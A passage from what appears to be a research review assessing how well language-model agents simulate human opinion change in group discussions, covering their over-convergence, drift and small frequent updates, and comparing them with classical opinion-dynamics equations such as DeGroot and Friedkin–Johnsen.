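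After fine-tuning, the model roughly reproduces the overall amount of convergence among people but does not predict which groups will converge. The change in private spread in a simulated group still differed from that in the matching human group by 0.56 on average, down from 0.80. That error is more than five times the average change among people. A twin's final private rating was off by about one point on the six-point scale, down from 1.8. The researchers also used messages from the test groups to decide which version of the fine-tuned model to keep, which may make its results look slightly better than they should.

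Chuang and colleagues fitted the DeGroot model to the same human discussions, with mixed results. In their version, each simulated person repeatedly averages their public opinion with their first partner's, and the best-fitting weight on the partner's opinion is 0.14. With that weight, the spread of public opinions fell by 0.37 (standard error 0.14), more than with any of the three untuned language models. However, the DeGroot model did well when the researchers scored its error group by group.

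A simulation can predict the average change correctly and still have larger errors for individual groups than an equation does. Suppose, as an invented example, that the spread of opinions rises by 0.5 in one human group and falls by 0.7 in another, an average change of −0.1. A simulation that swaps the two results gets the average exactly right but is off by 1.2 for each group. An equation that predicts −0.37 for both groups gives an average that is too low, but it is off by only 0.6 per group on average.

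The fitted equation also converges because it has no random element to represent the reasons people change their minds other than a partner's influence, some of which push opinions apart. Although the weight is only 0.14, both partners apply it, so the gap between them shrinks by 29% in each update and by half in two. The average spread of opinions is the measure that matters for a question such as whether AI makes people's values more alike, and the hand-coded rule did worse on it than the language models it is supposed to check.

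### Counting complete agreement

A simpler measure is the share of groups in which everybody gives the same final answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, applied it to 100 groups of people who had worked on a logic puzzle in a text chat, choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion. DeepSeek's V4 Flash played the agents, once in its ordinary chat mode and once in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

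Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on the scoring. About a fifth of the participants never wrote anything, and the lowest figure treats a silent member's last recorded selection as their final answer, so a group can be scored as disagreeing even when its active members reached consensus. Agents almost never stay silent. A researcher who ran the same scoring program on both would therefore report that full agreement was 62 or 72 percentage points more common among agents, but much of that gap would be an artefact of how silent members are scored.

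Shao therefore looked at the 45 groups in which every human had written at least one message. Of these, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which normally calls for caution. However, a different correction, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost identical gaps.

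Shao tested whether the agents agreed because they had found the puzzle's right answer. The test replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words like "maple" and "lantern", so that the model could not fall back on the well-known solution. Groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99% of the time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, which a pull toward the facts can't explain.

Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. On this question of opinion, the result was the opposite, and the agents kept their starting opinions more than the people had. This is weak evidence compared with the 107 topics in Chuang and colleagues' study, because it comes from a single run with five groups and 20 people. Still, it suggests that how much agents over-converge, and perhaps even whether they converge more or less than people, depends on the task and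 the prompt.

### Following others or drifting to the middle

Agents could be over-converging because they shift too easily toward their partners' opinions. In the DEBATE data, people tended to move toward the opinion of the first partner they met. The untuned Llama showed the same tendency more strongly, and fine-tuning brought it closer to the human level.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, measured conformity more directly. They used an earlier experiment in which people rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw how others had rated the same statement and why, and could then revise their rating. The researchers built 341 digital twins from participants' demographic details and personality scores. They ran all 1,023 cases, three rounds per person, through 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss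 families.

Their measure of social influence is a rank correlation between two quantities, written here for person $i$ with first rating $x_i$, revised rating $x_i'$ and peers' average rating $\bar x_{\text{peers}}$:

$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}\big(\bar x_{\text{peers}}-x_i,\ \ x_i'-x_i\big)$$

Someone who always moves toward the peers, and moves further when the gap is larger, has a value near 1. The value was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55. The difference from people was statistically significant for eight of those 11. The exception was Qwen3-4B, at −0.02. People also changed their ratings less than the models did.

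Neither comparison quite shows that the agents were giving in to their partners. A person who certainly disagrees can only meet partners who agree at least as much. If that person's twin drifts toward the middle for any reason, it also moves toward its partner, and the measure counts the drift as influence. In addition, the first rating $x_i$ appears with a minus sign on both sides of the formula, so a first rating that happens to be too low raises both quantities and produces a positive correlation without any influence. People's ratings vary by chance too, so the comparison still has some value. But Proma and colleagues ran their models with a high randomness setting, and the twins' first ratings were already poor.

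The models matched people's first ratings poorly. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.064, while the models differed from people by 0.28 to 1.40. The highest correlation between individual twins and the people they simulated was 0.31. Models that reason before answering gave "strongly disagree" most often. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have been rating the statements' accuracy instead of answering as the people they were meant to simulate.

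Isolating agents shows how much of their opinion change comes from one another's influence and how much is drift. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents, three on each side of a Korean policy question, discuss it for three rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the question. The researchers then repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were on average nearly the same as when the agents had discussed the question together. Although the agents had replied politely to one another in the discussions, most of their opinion change came from their own statements.

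In another test, Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their position and varied only its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When the program presented the argument as the agent's own previous statement, 81% to 93% switched.

Shao's puzzle groups fit that description less well. In chat mode, only 31% of groups agreed when agents could not see each other's messages, compared with 87% when they could, so most of the agreement depended on peers. In reasoning mode, 91% agreed without seeing messages and 100% agreed with them. The evidence that agents over-converge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so by conforming, and how much of the convergence comes from conforming seems to differ between models and even between two modes of one model.

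### Frequent small moves

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied single opinion updates in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 human updates.

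Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant. The prompt included the person's real first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details, personality scores and the same three comments.

On average, the models came close to people's final ratings. The mean difference between a person's final rating and the matching agent's ranged from −0.06 to +0.12. Only Llama-3.3-70B's difference was statistically significant after correcting for six tests, though GPT-5.2's would also have been significant without the correction. Differences were larger within some topics and sets of comments, but these cancelled out in the overall average.

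The errors for individuals were much bigger, between 0.64 and 0.90 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference, 0.01, but the second-largest individual error, 0.82. Individual errors are also easier to keep low than they appear, since an agent that repeated the rating it was given would be exactly right about the many people whose ratings didn't change.

The most consistent difference was in how ratings changed. People kept their first rating more often than the agents did, but when they changed it, they tended to change it by more. The agents kept shifting by a single point. They also gave too many neutral answers and, with a few exceptions, too few at either end of the scale. For all six models, the correlation between an agent's ranking of which comments were most impressive and the ranking given by the person it simulated was close to zero.

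In three of the models, removing the persona's demographic details, personality scores or both did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. But when the researchers removed the real first rating and the models had to guess it from the rest of the persona, all six got the distribution of first ratings wrong and then produced final ratings with a clear average bias.

Language models also change their choices too often in tasks that don't involve opinions. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which each player secretly picks a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players have 15 rounds and cannot talk, but after each round they all learn how far the total was above or below the target. If the total is 25 too high and three players each reasonably subtract 25, the next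 total will be 50 too low.

Human groups corrected by about 77% of the error on average, which would reduce a total that was 25 too high to about 6 too high. Groups of language models corrected by about 139%, which would make the same total about 10 too low, and they often kept swinging back and forth around the target. In groups of 10 to 17 people, 19% of players kept one number for a whole game with this kind of feedback and let the others adjust. No language model did this. The models tested (DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are now rather old, and choosing a number in a game is different from holding a conviction. But the game gives players no persona, political views or reason to please anyone, so the models' tendency to keep changing their numbers is not just a result of bad role-play.

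In the earlier loop between four people and an AI, the two people who never changed their opinions determined which opinions everyone else ended up with. A simulation cannot reproduce this result if its agents always change their opinions a little.

### From unbiased steps to false consensus

Pohl and colleagues found little average bias after one step, while Chuang and colleagues found clear over-convergence after three rounds. The two results are compatible. Suppose one person strongly disagrees (−2), another strongly agrees (+2), and neither changes their opinion, but the agents simulating them each move one point toward the middle, to −1 and +1. One agent is a point too high and the other a point too low, so the average error is zero, even though the gap between the agents is half the gap between the people.

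The same holds for any group. Let $h_i$ be the opinion that person $i$ really reaches, $\bar h$ the group's average, and $k$ a small pull toward that average in the language model. The agent's opinion is then

$$a_i=h_i-k\,(h_i-\bar h)$$

The errors $-k(h_i-\bar h)$ add up to zero whatever $k$ is, because deviations from an average always do. A test of the average error can't detect this pull, however many people take part. But the spread of the agents' opinions is only $1-k$ times that of the people's. If the real spread stays constant while each simulated round starts from the last one's result, then after $T$ rounds

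$$SD_{\text{agents}}=(1-k)^T\,SD_{\text{people}}$$

If $k=0.05$, an agent two points from the average is off by 0.1 after one step, which is too small to notice among individual errors of 0.64 or more. The agents keep 86% of the human spread after three rounds, 36% after 20, and 8% after 50. This loss never accumulates in the one-step experiment because every agent starts from a real person's rating. A full simulation may lose spread faster than the formula implies, since its agents read one another's increasingly moderate messages, while those in the one-step experiment read fixed Reddit comments.

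Pohl and colleagues use the broader term "simulation drift" for when the opinions agents bring into each new round move away from those real people would hold at that point. This can happen even if the simulation began with real data. Their models were accurate only when they started from real opinions, so each round gives the next a less accurate starting point. The drift could be toward agreement, but it could equally carry the whole group to one side.

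This goes beyond what they tested if it is taken as a prediction about long simulations. They found that the models fail when they start from guessed opinions, and a bad starting guess is a larger error than one round produces. Chuang and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Over three rounds, their twins made larger errors when they reacted to their own earlier messages than when they saw what people had really written. Nobody has followed matched humans and agents for the 50 or 100 rounds that simulations of value change often run.

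In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a lasting attachment to initial opinions eventually stops the spread of opinions from shrinking. Language-model agents seem to have little such attachment. He et al. fitted the model to their agents' discussions and estimated an average susceptibility to others' opinions of more than 80%. If everyone in a group gives equal weight to all opinions, a susceptibility of 80% leaves a fifth of the original spread.

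The attachment also depends heavily on what the program keeps in the prompt. When Chuang and colleagues deleted the initial rating and first post from the memory of agents played by GPT-4o mini, private spread fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. Jang and colleagues found that one line restating an agent's starting position sharply reduced the number that changed sides, in all six models. Shao's puzzle groups converged less when the prompt told agents to stay in their role, but repeating the starting answer on every turn did not reduce convergence further. Perhaps reminders have less effect on questions the model treats as solvable. Reminders are also a crude fix, because one strong enough to hold an agent to its position may stop it from changing its mind when the person it simulates would.

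### Tests with newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or old. The most recent test with real deliberation data, by Jang and colleagues, used GPT-6 Sol, the smaller GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 and two other models. The data came from a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel that discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, then had the agents discuss the question in groups of six.

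Opinion on the human panel hardly changed during its three-day session. Among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors went from 59.3% to 59.2%. In the simulations, support changed by up to 18 percentage points, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, even though each model correctly named the human panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly.

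Here too, agents that saw only their own statements ended within nine points of those that had a discussion. The comparison with the panel is somewhat unfair to the agents, which read short summaries and wrote three statements each, while panel members heard and questioned experts for days. It also covers only totals, because individual answers from the later surveys are not public. Many panel members may have changed sides in both directions without altering the totals.

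More capable models may even be worse at this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares simulated with real participants in 15 experiments, which measure responses to different conditions and not opinion change in a discussion. With Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, the average error in the size of the experimental effects was 0.80, in units of the spread in participants' answers. With GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was between 1.25 and 3.90. Part of the reason is again that simulated people's answers vary too little. An effect in these units is a difference divided by a spread, so it becomes very large when simulated people answer alike. In one experiment, each of the three stronger models gave answers that did not vary at all within a pair of conditions.

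Pohl and colleagues found a more favourable trend among smaller models. In additional runs with the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families, the error for individuals generally fell as model size increased, but the average bias followed no pattern. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The closest was GPT-6 Sol, which was run with its reasoning switched off in the deliberation study. No one has yet tested a model of its class in the four-person discussions, which provide the best measurements of over-convergence.

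## Where language-model agents do better than equations

Language-model agents agree too readily and can drift toward positions that nobody in the group held. These faults justify going back to equations only if equations do better, which modellers have seldom checked. The shortage of evidence that Flache and colleagues complained of affects both the rules for individuals and the group outcomes those rules predict. A later review, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), says language models should be used only if they reproduce real individual and social behaviour, a condition that most hand-coded rules would not have met either.

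### Tests of the equations on people

Some researchers have since run the missing tests. In *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), Keijzer, Mäs and Flache began with conflicting model predictions about filter bubbles, the selections of like-minded content that platforms show their users. In their simulation of 50 agents, an agent hears an opinion from someone inside its bubble and moves toward it if the two disagree a little, or away from it if they disagree a lot. Wide bubbles produce consensus if only very large disagreements repel agents, but they split the population into two extreme camps if agents are easily repelled. What a platform should do therefore depends on how much disagreement it takes to repel people, which the simulation cannot determine.

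Researchers recruited people on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after showing them arguments from different ideological positions. People moved toward the arguments, and moved further when the source seemed ideologically close to them. Evidence that anyone moved away was weak and limited to very large disagreements. When the researchers used these estimates in their simulation, less personalised feeds reduced polarization. In *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, a talk about an online experiment, Mäs reports that opinions shifted linearly toward the average of other people's, roughly as the DeGroot model assumes.

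These results favour averaging over repulsion, but they don't settle the choice between the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules. At a person's first update, the present opinion and the initial opinion are the same, so the Friedkin–Johnsen rule becomes

$$x_i(1)=x_i(0)+s_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(0)-x_i(0)\Big)$$

This is an ordinary averaging step with less weight on other people. Over many steps it gives different results from the DeGroot rule, but an experiment that measures a single change of opinion cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would need repeated measurements of the same people, and He and colleagues call the scarcity of such data a fundamental challenge for the field. The equations therefore have some support for a single step but little for the long runs in which modellers use them.

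### Vaccines, Ukraine and a US election

The most detailed evidence for language-model agents comes from Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*. They simulated Twitter users arguing about COVID-19 vaccines, Twitter users discussing the war in Ukraine in August 2022, and Bluesky users discussing the 2024 US presidential election. They kept about 1,000 highly active users from each network, and the agents started with those users' real posts and connections.

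A simulation ran for 2,000 steps. In each step, one randomly chosen agent read a few posts, and the language model wrote the agent's next post and classified its current stance as for, against or neutral. Then, with probability $p$, the model chose someone for the agent to unfollow and, from a short list of candidates, someone to follow. The published prompt contains no instruction to prefer like-minded people.

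The main baseline was an equation-based model that Sasahara and colleagues published in 2021. As Gu and colleagues describe it, each user's opinion moves toward the opinions of the people they follow, and a user who changes a connection always drops the most different contact and follows the most similar candidate. A second baseline changed opinions and connections at random.

The table gives the equation's result, then the range across five language models. The first four rows show the average error against the real network, so lower is better. The last row shows how often a simulation gave the right new stance for users whose real stance had changed.

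| Measure | Vaccines | Ukraine | US election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division into communities | 0.064; 0.026–0.029 | 0.035; 0.019–0.023 | 0.026; 0.016–0.024 |
| Clustering (contacts who also know each other) | 0.021; 0.007–0.011 | 0.014; 0.007–0.017 | 0.015; 0.003–0.008 |
| Average path between two users | 0.295; 0.248–0.258 | 0.132; 0.051–0.068 | 0.017; 0.036–0.044 |
| Tendency of like-minded users to connect | 0.070; 0.029–0.033 | 0.091; 0.077–0.084 | 0.002; 0.006–0.013 |
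| Correct stance among users who changed | 34%; 34–40% | 41%; 39–46% | 40%; 37–45% |

The agents did better than the equation in 47 of 60 comparisons of network structure (five models, three networks, four measures). The gain is clearest in the vaccine network, where every model cut the error in community structure by more than half. In the election network, the equation beat all five models on two of the four measures. Even random changes had a lower path-length error in that network (0.026) than any language model.

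The last row matters most for value change, and the agents' advantage is much smaller there. Averaged over the five models, the agents beat the equation by 3.6 percentage points on vaccines, 0.8 on Ukraine and 0.2 on the election. Random changes scored 33%. Gu and colleagues don't give the number of users who changed, but if it was 150 in a network of 1,000, chance alone would typically shift a score by about four points.

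The score also favours agents that change stance too often. Gu and colleagues had good reason to restrict it to users who changed, because most users never do, and a simulation can reach 80% to 90% accuracy overall by rarely changing anyone's stance. But the restriction means that an agent is not penalised for changing a stance that the real user kept. An agent that started with the right stance and always switched, choosing at random between the other two labels, would score 50%, more than any model in the study. Pohl and colleagues found that agents do change their ratings more often than people.

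### Tuning, reading and hindsight

Gu and colleagues tuned the rewiring probability $p$ to the data. The values that best reproduced the real network were 0.03 for the election, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine. They report no similar search for the weights in the equation, whereas Chuang and colleagues did fit the DeGroot weight to the DEBATE discussions. The equation's treatment of connections is also extreme, because a user who always drops the most different contact soon has mostly like-minded contacts. Unsurprisingly, the equation exaggerated the division into communities, and on Ukraine it did so by so much that it performed worse than random changes (0.035 against 0.030). A rule with some randomness in the choice of contacts would have been a stronger baseline.

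The runs were also short. With 2,000 steps for about 1,000 users, the average agent posts twice. At $p=0.03$, only around 60 connections change in the whole election network, so the results there reveal little about the simulation's strengths or weaknesses.

A fitted equation would still have less information than the agents, because it receives one number per user while the language model receives what the user has written. Some users' posts presumably show that they are wavering, and a model that detects this could predict a switch without representing how other people's posts affect them. That would be a good reason to use language models, but the advantage would come from inferring people's present opinions, not from simulating how they update them. Running the agents with only their own past posts would separate the two. Gu and colleagues don't include such a run, though the earlier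 experiments with isolated agents suggest that it could change the interpretation considerably. In the election data, the "real" stances come from a procedure that itself uses a language model, so some of the agreement may reflect two models interpreting posts in the same way.

The models' training data may also have included how the arguments turned out. By the time developers trained them, the internet was full of accounts of the vaccine debate and the first months of the war in Ukraine. Memorised tweets are a smaller worry than general information about which camps held firm and which arguments spread. The election offers a partial check, because Qwen2-72B and GPT-4o mini came out in mid-2024, before its result. In that case, both predicted changes of stance slightly worse than the equation. Qwen had the highest score of all on Ukraine and the lowest of the five models on the election.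 Hindsight could explain that pattern, but Qwen was also the weakest on vaccines, where hindsight should have helped. Gu and colleagues report no test for exposure to these outcomes. Such a test matters for forecasts of how people will respond to future AI systems, because no training text describes those responses.

In another analysis, they gave all five models the same series of choices about whom to unfollow and follow. Any two models made the same pair of choices only about 30% of the time, yet on vaccines, all five models' errors in community structure fell between 0.026 and 0.029. So we can't tell from a good match with the final network which model, if any, chooses as people do.

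These results also show the agents' usual drift toward agreement. In Gu and colleagues' plots of the vaccine network over time, the two large communities simulated with GPT-4o mini moved closer together, while the real ones stayed clearly apart.

### An Italian campaign and OpinioNet

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, calibrated their agents with about 19 million tweets around the 2022 Italian election. In each run, one of two Llama models without the usual safety training played 100 agents on an artificial social network for 21 simulated days. The researchers used the tweets to set each agent's political coalition, level of activity and typical rudeness, but not its opinions. Every supporter of a coalition began with that coalition's position on civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and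 a state income for poor people.

At the end of each day, the language model updated the opinions of the agents that had been active. The researchers also ran the Friedkin–Johnsen equation on the network the agents had formed. Both methods generally moved opinions toward neutral. The equation did so smoothly, while the language model did so in jumps, probably because it had to pick one of five labels. The methods differed most on civil rights, where the equation moved several coalitions gradually toward neutral, but the language model moved one centrist coalition to full approval and left the others unchanged.

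The study has no record of how real supporters' opinions changed, so nobody knows which version was closer to the truth. The agents' agreement with the equation suggests, if anything, that a method needing much less computation would have given similar averages, so it can't count as an advantage over the equation.

Composta and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour with real behaviour by correlating the two across the four coalitions. For the share of replies that stayed within a coalition, the smaller model reached a median correlation of 0.85 with a recommender that favoured popular posts from followed users, against 0.6 with random recommendations. About 91% of the correlations for such replies were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the agents, because with only four values a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test. Replies between coalitions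 gave twelve values and so a fairer test, and their median correlations were only 0.17 to 0.4. Composta and colleagues conclude that such simulations are far from ready for quantitative prediction. They contrast their result with that of Gao and colleagues (2023), whose S3 system reportedly reproduced the spread of information, emotions and attitudes in real networks.

OpinioNet, which Xinyi Liu, Dachun Sun and colleagues presented in *Beliefs in Motion* (2026), may be the most direct success. According to Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, it followed real opinion trajectories on social media better than the Friedkin–Johnsen model and both versions of bounded confidence. Their account is a single sentence that gives no dataset or margin. In it, they describe OpinioNet's agents as representing ideological communities rather than individuals, and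 as responding to outside events as well as to each other. None of the three equations, in its standard form, has a term for outside events. If the researchers did not add one, OpinioNet could have won because its agents had information about those events, even if they updated their beliefs no better than the equations did. The right comparison would be with an equation that includes such a term.

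### Polarization without instructions

In the first experiment by Chuang and colleagues, groups stayed divided mainly when the agents were instructed to show confirmation bias. Other simulations have produced opposing camps without that instruction, which would be an advantage over simply averaging beliefs.

Whether agents polarize seems to depend partly on the topic. Composta and colleagues describe a study by Piao and colleagues (2025), *Emergence of Human-like Polarization among Large Language Model Agents*, in which agents converged on factual matters such as the shape of the earth and polarized on political ones. However, agents do not always polarize on political topics. Composta and colleagues' own agents discussed four political issues and mostly drifted toward neutral, regardless of the model, network or recommender used, and partisan agents in debates run by Taubenfeld and colleagues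 became more moderate.

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also report polarization and echo chambers, groups in which people hear mostly views like their own. They evaluate their simulation by comparing it with two equation-based models, bounded confidence and Friedkin–Johnsen, and by measuring how closed the groups are. Such a comparison can show that agents produce a pattern known from equations, but not why.

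The results also depend on the choice of language model. Before turning to real data, Gu and colleagues simulated an artificial debate about COVID-19 vaccines in which most agents began near neutral and could change their connections. ChatGPT's agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini's moved toward a shared positive view. When asked for a tweet at −1, the most anti-vaccine position, Gemini often wrote something neutral or even supportive. Researchers who each tried only one of these models would have reached opposite conclusions about whether such debates polarize.

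Researchers also mean different things by polarization. In a later test, Gu and colleagues varied how the platform suggested new contacts and found that recommending friends of friends increased "stance polarization" the most. They measured it as

$$P=|p_{\text{for}}-p_{\text{against}}|$$

where the two terms are the shares of posts for and against vaccination. Two hostile camps of equal size score 0 on this measure, and a population in complete agreement scores 1. Since most users in this network already favoured vaccines, a higher score may simply mean that the majority grew. The finding is then closer to over-convergence than to a split.

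Their experiment with invented news gives a better idea of what language-model agents could add. Partway through the vaccine simulation, agents began to see either a report of a triumphant trial or an alarming report of hospitalisations and sudden deaths after vaccination. The average opinion hardly moved without any news, but it rose with either report. An averaging rule could not produce the rise after the alarming report, because a source more hostile than the group can only pull the group's average down.

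Gu and colleagues explain that the pro-vaccine majority answered the alarming report with supportive posts, which other agents then read. People may well do the same, and a model that represents opinions only as numbers would need an extra rule to include this behavior. But a chatbot's training against misinformation could produce the same replies, whatever personas the agents were given. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache found only weak signs that people move away from a message they reject. Because the news in the simulation was invented, there are no real reactions to compare with the simulated ones.

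## The updating rules that language-model agents appear to follow

Researchers can record how much language-model agents' opinions change during a simulation and look for an equation that reproduces those changes. If a simple equation reproduces them well, the simulation still contains an updating rule, even though nobody wrote down its weights or thresholds.

### Working backwards from a discussion

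The method is ordinary curve fitting. A program takes the agents' scored messages and searches for the weights and susceptibilities that bring the equation's predictions closest to the recorded opinions, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. For bounded confidence, the researcher tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest error.

Suppose an agent starts at 0.2, its peers stay at 0.8, and its next three opinions are 0.44, 0.54 and 0.57. A DeGroot agent with a weight of 0.4 on its peers would make the same first step, covering 40% of the gap, but would then move to 0.58 and 0.67 and approach 0.8. This agent slows down sooner. A Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a susceptibility of 0.8, and equal weights on the agent's own current opinion and its peers', fits much better, since it gives 0.44, 0.54 and 0.57 and settles at 0.6.

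An agent that ignores its peers and moves 60% of the remaining distance to a fixed position of 0.6 in every round produces exactly the same numbers as the Friedkin–Johnsen agent. The researcher would wrongly report a susceptibility of 0.8 for it. Repeating the discussion with the peers at 0.4 would reveal the mistake, because the Friedkin–Johnsen agent would then settle at 0.33, while the other would still settle at 0.6.

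### Five agents and 20 rounds

He et al. fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to their agents' discussions about Noah. Five agents running on the same language model each started with a different stance and posted messages for 20 rounds. The researchers then tested a group with one agent on each of five language models. The table gives the Friedkin–Johnsen results.

| Model | Average susceptibility, five agents on one model | Total error of that fit | Susceptibility in the mixed group |
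|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.86 |

He and colleagues conclude that the agents are largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except for those running on Mistral Large. Those agents had the highest estimated susceptibility, 0.98, but the model fit them worst, so this estimate is the least reliable of the five.

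The researchers fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen equations to separate sets of discussions, and the agents' first opinions stayed in the prompt only in the Friedkin–Johnsen set. The DeGroot fits had smaller errors for every model, but because the discussions differed, the errors don't show which equation describes language models better. On the same discussions, Friedkin–Johnsen could fit at least as closely as DeGroot, because DeGroot is Friedkin–Johnsen with the susceptibility fixed at 1.

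Both equations also have many adjustable numbers. For five agents, the Friedkin–Johnsen model has 25 (20 weights and five susceptibilities) with which to reproduce 95 opinions, and the researchers judged it on the discussion they had fitted it to. Probine and colleagues found that giving every connection between agents its own weight reduced the error on the discussions used for fitting, but made little difference on new ones and sometimes made the predictions worse.

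In the mixed group, Mistral Large went from the most susceptible model to the least, and GPT-4o mini went from the least susceptible to almost fully susceptible. Susceptibility measured in one group therefore did not hold in another. The reversal could be due to the other models in the group, the starting stance or chance, because each model had only one starting stance in the mixed group.

Fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model to agents whose prompts imitate it is also somewhat circular. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about earlier studies, but it reports a close fit for ordinary groups of agents too.

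### The right speed and the wrong destination

Yazici and colleagues tested the DeGroot model more strictly by putting its weights into the prompts. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work for 80 rounds. Each prompt told the agent to give its own previous opinion a weight of 60% or 80% and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Because the weights and initial opinions are known, the DeGroot model predicts a specific consensus without any fitted parameters. This consensus is an average of the initial opinions that gives more weight to central agents.

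The agents usually came close to consensus, but not the predicted one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction missed their final opinions by 0.32 on average. When the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions, and groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism.

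Yet the same equation predicted quite accurately how fast disagreement would shrink. In theory, the number of rounds it takes to halve is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number that comes closer to 1 when agents have few neighbours or rely mostly on themselves. At $\lambda_2=0.8$, disagreement should halve about every three rounds. The measured times followed this curve closely.

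A weak pull toward the model's own position could explain both results. Suppose that, besides averaging, every agent moves 3% of the way toward one fixed point in each round. At $\lambda_2=0.8$, the halving time falls only from 3.1 to 2.7 rounds, which would be easy to miss. But after 80 rounds, the initial opinions account for 9% of the group's average and the fixed point for the other 91%.

Some of the averaging also came from the researchers' instructions. When they removed the weights from the prompts, the final spread of opinions doubled from 0.083 to 0.165.

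### Which parts of the equations matter

Probine and colleagues compared eight equations built from the same few parts. Leaving out the preference for like-minded neighbours, the fullest version is

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_{\text{self}}\,x_i(t)+\lambda_{\text{peers}}\,\bar x_i(t)+\lambda_0\,x_i(0)+\lambda_b\,b$$

Here $\bar x_i(t)$ is the average opinion of the agents that agent $i$ hears, and the four weights add up to 1. The first three terms make up the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The last term pulls every agent toward the same position $b$, whatever its persona or neighbours.

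The researchers had groups of 30 agents, running on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. For each model and topic, they fitted the equations to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. Adding the pull toward $b$ cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and 56% to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma, it reduced the error on two of the three topics. But it barely improved predictions of how much disagreement remained.

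The differences between the classical models hardly mattered. The weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04, so the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted no better than DeGroot. A smooth version of bounded confidence, in which influence fades with the distance between opinions, changed the error by a few percent at most. Bounded confidence with a wide threshold is plain averaging, so a good fit means little unless the threshold is narrow. This caveat applies to a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues, mentioned by Probine and colleagues, in which bounded confidence described single steps well.

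For several combinations of model and topic, an equation with no social influence gave the best predictions. Taken literally, this means those agents appeared to debate but moved toward the model's position without influencing one another.

With the fitted weights, a group that starts in unanimous disagreement can end in agreement without ever hearing an argument from the other side. If 30 agents start at −1 (complete disagreement) on a claim about gun control, Llama's weights (0.669 on the agent's own opinion, 0.004 on its peers', 0.038 on its initial opinion and 0.289 on $b=0.85$) move the group to −0.46, −0.10 and +0.14 in three steps, and it ends at 0.63. With Gemma's weights, the group crosses zero only at the seventh step and ends at 0.39.

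Part of this pull may come from the measurement. An agent's score is based on the sentence in the prompt that assigns its stance until it first posts, and on its posts after that. If the scoring program rates a blunt "completely opposed" as more extreme than a paragraph arguing the same view, every agent will seem to move when it first posts. Probine and colleagues accept that $b$ may reflect the prompt and the scoring as well as the model's leanings, and they don't treat it as a trait of the model.

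The study also helps explain why He and colleagues got good fits without such a term, since a language model should have no position on Noah. A model will rarely be so neutral on questions about values.

### Hidden anchors

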